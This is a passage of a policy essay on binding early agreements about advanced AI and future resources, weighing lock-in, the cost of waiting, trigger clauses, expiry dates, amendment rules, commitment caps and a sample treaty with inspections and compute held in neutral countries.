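*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple example of how AI could make rules permanent, in which a regime saves a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its workforce with fresh copies. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) also argues that AI could make commitments bind indefinitely. Both arguments depend on AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers intended, which developers can't yet guarantee. They show that permanent rules may become possible, not that anyone will create them.

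The possibility of lock-in (a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse for a very long time) makes a mistake much more harmful. A bad rule with a 5 per cent chance of repeal each year will last 20 years on average, while one with a 0.1 per cent chance will last 1,000 years. But the possibility of lock-in also makes it more dangerous to have no agreement, because a winner who had promised nothing could make its own rule permanent. It is therefore a reason both to be careful about what an early agreement fixes and to prevent any one party from fixing everything alone.

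### Can the decision wait?

The case for waiting is that people will probably know more later, and may have superintelligent advisers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, a laboratory gains little by screening more compounds by hand today.

In Forethought's paper on early deals, Fin Moorhouse considers the main danger to be that people will decide unwisely. Children can't take on debt or sign long employment contracts, because adults doubt that they understand what they would be giving up. People deciding what to do with a share of a galaxy may be in a similar position. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became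 extremely rich.

However, some decisions cannot be postponed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a group might use moderately advanced AI to take over a country before superintelligence exists. Nobody else could then use a superintelligent system to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

The same paper lists opportunities that close early. Governments are setting precedents now, for instance on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Time lags also matter, partly because politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have taken office long before. Uncertainty about who will hold power won't last either.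 Almost every American might now support a rule that no small group may take complete control of the government, but anyone close to gaining that control would have a reason to oppose it.

Only the last of these reasons requires parties to bind themselves before they know the outcome. A government worried about time lags can train officials and draft treaties without signing anything, and one worried about precedents can adopt a rule it expects to revise.

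### The price of waiting

Moorhouse's figures for the US and China can be used to roughly compare the harm from binding early with the harm from waiting, though he doesn't do this himself. The surplus from a deal is 9,800 units at even odds, and it shrinks if the governments wait and one of them pulls ahead. Waiting is then better only if it leads to terms good enough to make up the loss. The last column shows how much more valuable each remaining unit would have to be.

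| Odds when they finally sign | Surplus | Lost by waiting | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 9,709 | 1% | 1% |
| 70 to 30 | 9,353 | 5% | 5% |
| 80 to 20 | 8,409 | 14% | 17% |
| 90 to 10 | 6,016 | 39% | 63% |
| 95 to 5 | 3,688 | 62% | 166% |

Waiting does little harm while the race is close, but the harm rises steeply once one side pulls ahead. Two governments with nearly equal chances of winning could spend a year improving a draft and lose almost nothing, as long as neither suddenly took the lead in that time. In an AI race, they might not get much warning before that happened.

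The calculation assumes that a deal will hold no matter when the parties sign it. Suppose an early deal has a 50 per cent chance of holding, while a later one, with tested inspections, has a 90 per cent chance. The early deal is then worth 4,900 units on average and the later one about 5,400, even if the odds have moved to 90 to 10 and the terms are no better. The table also treats a bad deal as merely worth less, but a deal that permanently allowed some atrocity could be worse than no deal, and no surplus would make up for it. The surplus leaves out people outside the two countries, who might benefit greatly from a delay that got them into the negotiations.

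Whether to bind early depends partly on what the agreement would fix. A guarantee that neither side will destroy the other is unlikely to look like a mistake later, and the chance to obtain it may disappear. Detailed rules for using distant stars or for the rights of AI systems are much more likely to be wrong, and agreement on most of them doesn't depend on the parties not knowing who will win. Designers have several tools for treating the two kinds of rule differently.

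### Triggers and brackets

A trigger clause lets parties agree on a rule that applies only in extreme circumstances. If those circumstances never arise, a mistake in the rule does no harm.

The threshold has to be easy to recognise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people agree in advance to treat the intelligence explosion as having begun once AI does, say, half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance may seem too modest to justify a response. But AI already writes most of the leading developers' code, and whether that counts as half of the researchers' work depends on how one measures it. Those developers also hold most of the records needed to measure it.

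A single threshold can give parties a reason to stop just below it. If a firm owed 20 per cent of all its profit once that profit passed $100 billion, it would keep all of a $99 billion profit but only about $81 billion of a $101 billion profit. It would have to make about $124 billion to keep more than it would at $99 billion. Rising brackets like the Windfall Clause's avoid this problem, and their small early payments serve as a trial run. However, there is no time for a trial run if profits jump from nothing to the top bracket within a year.

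### What happens if nobody agrees?

A review clause and an expiry date both make the parties reconsider an agreement. If they then fail to agree, the old rule continues under a review clause, as it would in Antarctica, but ends under an expiry date. A review clause therefore favours whoever likes the existing rule, and an expiry date favours whoever would do well without it.

In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought's William MacAskill recommends expiry dates for major new laws and institutions, especially where nobody yet knows what the right rule is. He suggests a term of about 20 years, or one that ends after the world has done a certain amount of computation, since so much could change in one year of an intelligence explosion. His example is the satellite consortium Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent agreements started after five years,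 and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill credits the temporary terms with persuading countries other than the US to join.

Intelsat's members were dividing up a useful service, and no member could conquer the others if the talks failed. Where losing would be dangerous, a fixed term can set off a race to gain strength before it ends. Suppose two states split 100 units a year equally under a 20-year treaty, then renegotiate for another 20 years. In the last five years of the first treaty, one state could spend 5 units a year on becoming stronger so that it could demand 60 units a year instead of 50. It would spend 25 units and gain 200 over the next term. The other state would see this and do the same, and they would probably renew the treaty on equal terms, each 25 units poorer, unless one got far enough ahead to stop negotiating.

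Each state also wants to start before the other, so the race may begin long before the treaty ends. Moorhouse warns that the original deal might then break down. Under a permanent treaty that both expected to hold, the same spending would gain them nothing.

The United States went through a milder version with its national bank. Congress chartered the first one for 20 years in 1791 and refused to renew it in 1811, when the House dropped the bill by one vote and the vice-president broke a tie against it in the Senate. The next year the country went to war with Britain without a national bank. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a 20-year charter for a second one. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, asked for renewal four years early. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal and withdrew the government's deposits, and Biddle cut lending sharply, partly to pressure Congress into saving the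 bank. He failed, and the charter lapsed in 1836 after the kind of struggle Madison's letter had predicted.

Designers can discourage the race by limiting how much can change at renewal. If the shares in the example could move by only one unit a year, spending 25 units would bring in only 20, so neither state would have reason to race. But the limit has to remain in force after the treaty expires, which makes the treaty partly permanent.

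### Who has to consent to a change?

An amendment rule sets how many parties must agree before the terms change. Requiring everyone's consent protects a weak party's share, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a change is clearly sensible and each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting it. The chance that all parties agree is 81 per cent with two parties, 28 per cent with 12 and about 6 per cent with 26. If the rule required only three-quarters of the 26 to agree, the change would pass about 99 per cent of the time.

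Real governments bargain and copy one another, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that an agreement with many members should require unanimity for very little. It could require unanimity to change each party's guaranteed share and let a large majority change everything else, such as definitions and inspection methods. But technical rules can decide who gets the money. A majority that can redefine "profit" can reduce a party's share without changing the percentage. A veto over findings of cheating is even worse, because the cheat can use it, as the Security Council shows.

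### Caps on what anyone can commit

Capping how much people can commit limits the damage from a foolish promise. Moorhouse suggests that individuals might commit at most 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources. If Russia had let people sell only a tenth of each voucher, those who sold too cheaply would still have had the rest when they understood its value.

The cap has to cover all of a person's deals together, because someone who signed away 10 per cent of what remained in each of 20 separate deals would be left with 12 per cent. A cap also rules out some sensible deals. If two governments limited their agreement to a tenth of future resources, they could still compete for the other nine-tenths.

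Moorhouse also considers testing whether people understand a deal before letting them sign it. Such a test would have protected many Russians, but whoever wrote it would decide who could take part. People also already disagree about how much understanding to require for decisions such as organ donation.

### Reasons to cancel

Courts can already release people from contracts they signed under threat or because of certain mistakes. Moorhouse thinks early deals might need broader grounds for release, and that the parties could agree that a deal will be cancelled if a future AI model judges that they reasoned badly when they signed. The model would have to separate bad reasoning from bad luck, because one side of an insurance deal always wishes afterwards that it hadn't signed, and will argue that signing was a mistake.

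The party that ends up winning is likely to regret an early agreement most, and it may also have the most influence over the judge. The pope who annulled Magna Carta, on the grounds that the barons had forced King John to accept it, was John's overlord and ally.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state withdraw from a treaty, in narrow circumstances, if conditions have changed fundamentally in a way the parties didn't foresee. A thousandfold rise in the stakes would give a state that wanted to leave a promising argument. Drafters can weaken that argument by writing down that they expect such a rise may happen and intend the agreement to cover it. This would also make it harder for signatories to claim that they never understood what they were promising, but it might make them less willing to sign.

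### Keeping options open

Governments could instead commit to very little now and prepare to act later. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI regulation, Winter and Bullock want governments to build that capacity by collecting information from AI companies, protecting whistleblowers, learning to test models, and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They think this would cost taxpayers some money but hardly slow innovation.

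Much of this is easy to recommend because it would be useful under almost any later policy. But a government that can regulate may choose not to, or may use its new powers to help one faction. The chance to make a deal before anyone knows who will win also disappears with time.

A temporary ban can preserve options that would otherwise disappear. For example, MacAskill's proposed limits on travel beyond the Solar System would give people time to decide how to govern other stars before somebody claims them. But a ban puts whoever is ready to act first at the greatest disadvantage, and it doesn't restrain countries that refuse to join. It may also never end, which is why American officials opposed a temporary ban on Antarctic mining.

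### A sample agreement

Two powers with similar prospects might combine these tools as follows. The terms are only an illustration, and no government has proposed them.

1. From the day of signing, each party lets the other's inspectors count its large data centres and measure the power they use.
2. A party owes nothing until its yearly income passes five times its level at signing. It then owes 5 per cent of its income between five and fifty times that level, and 10 per cent of anything above.
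3. Three-quarters of each payment goes to the other party and a quarter to the rest of the world.
4. No later agreement between the parties may raise what either owes above a tenth of its income.
5. Each party keeps a quarter of its computing capacity in neutral countries, which will switch it off if arbitrators find that the party has refused to pay.
6. The parties review the agreement every five years. Arbitrators may update its technical definitions. Changing anything else requires both parties' consent, and the old terms continue until they agree.
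7. Neither party may claim anything beyond the Solar System for 20 years. This ban then ends unless both renew it.
8. Arbitrators may cancel a term if a party lied about its capabilities or signed under threat. Growth in either party's wealth, however large, is not a reason to cancel, because both expect that it may happen.

Suppose both parties start with an income of 10 units. Twelve years later one of them has 200, and it owes 7.5, or less than 4 per cent. The payment is small enough to make without much difficulty, and the parties learn whether the inspectors and arbitrators can do their jobs. At the next review the richer party asks for lower rates, the other party refuses, and the old terms continue.

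Then the leader's income jumps to 10,000. It owes about 970 units, of which about 730 go to its rival. Suppose the leader would lose a quarter of its income if it refused to pay and the neutral countries switched off its machines. With the logarithmic utility of Moorhouse's model, it does better to pay as long as it thinks there is at least a 36 per cent chance that they will act. If it values every unit equally, the chance has to be about 39 per cent. The threat can be fairly mild because the debt is under a tenth of the leader's income. If the leader had promised half its income, even the certain loss of a quarter would not deter it from refusing.

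The seventh article does badly because, as the twentieth year approaches, the leader has a strong incentive to build spacecraft and no reason to renew the ban. The parties could let the ban continue until both agreed to end it, but if they never agreed, that might permanently keep everyone from reaching the stars. They could also forbid building the spacecraft, which would require far more intrusive inspections.

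The fifth article also has a weakness. A leader that planned to stop paying would first build more capacity at home, and the inspectors would have to notice in time for the neutral countries to act. If the leader already had a decisive strategic advantage, it might seize the foreign data centres or frighten the host countries into leaving them on. Both governments would probably try to remove the article during negotiations, since it would put part of their most valuable industry under other countries' control. Without it, the leader would lose nothing under the agreement by refusing to pay.
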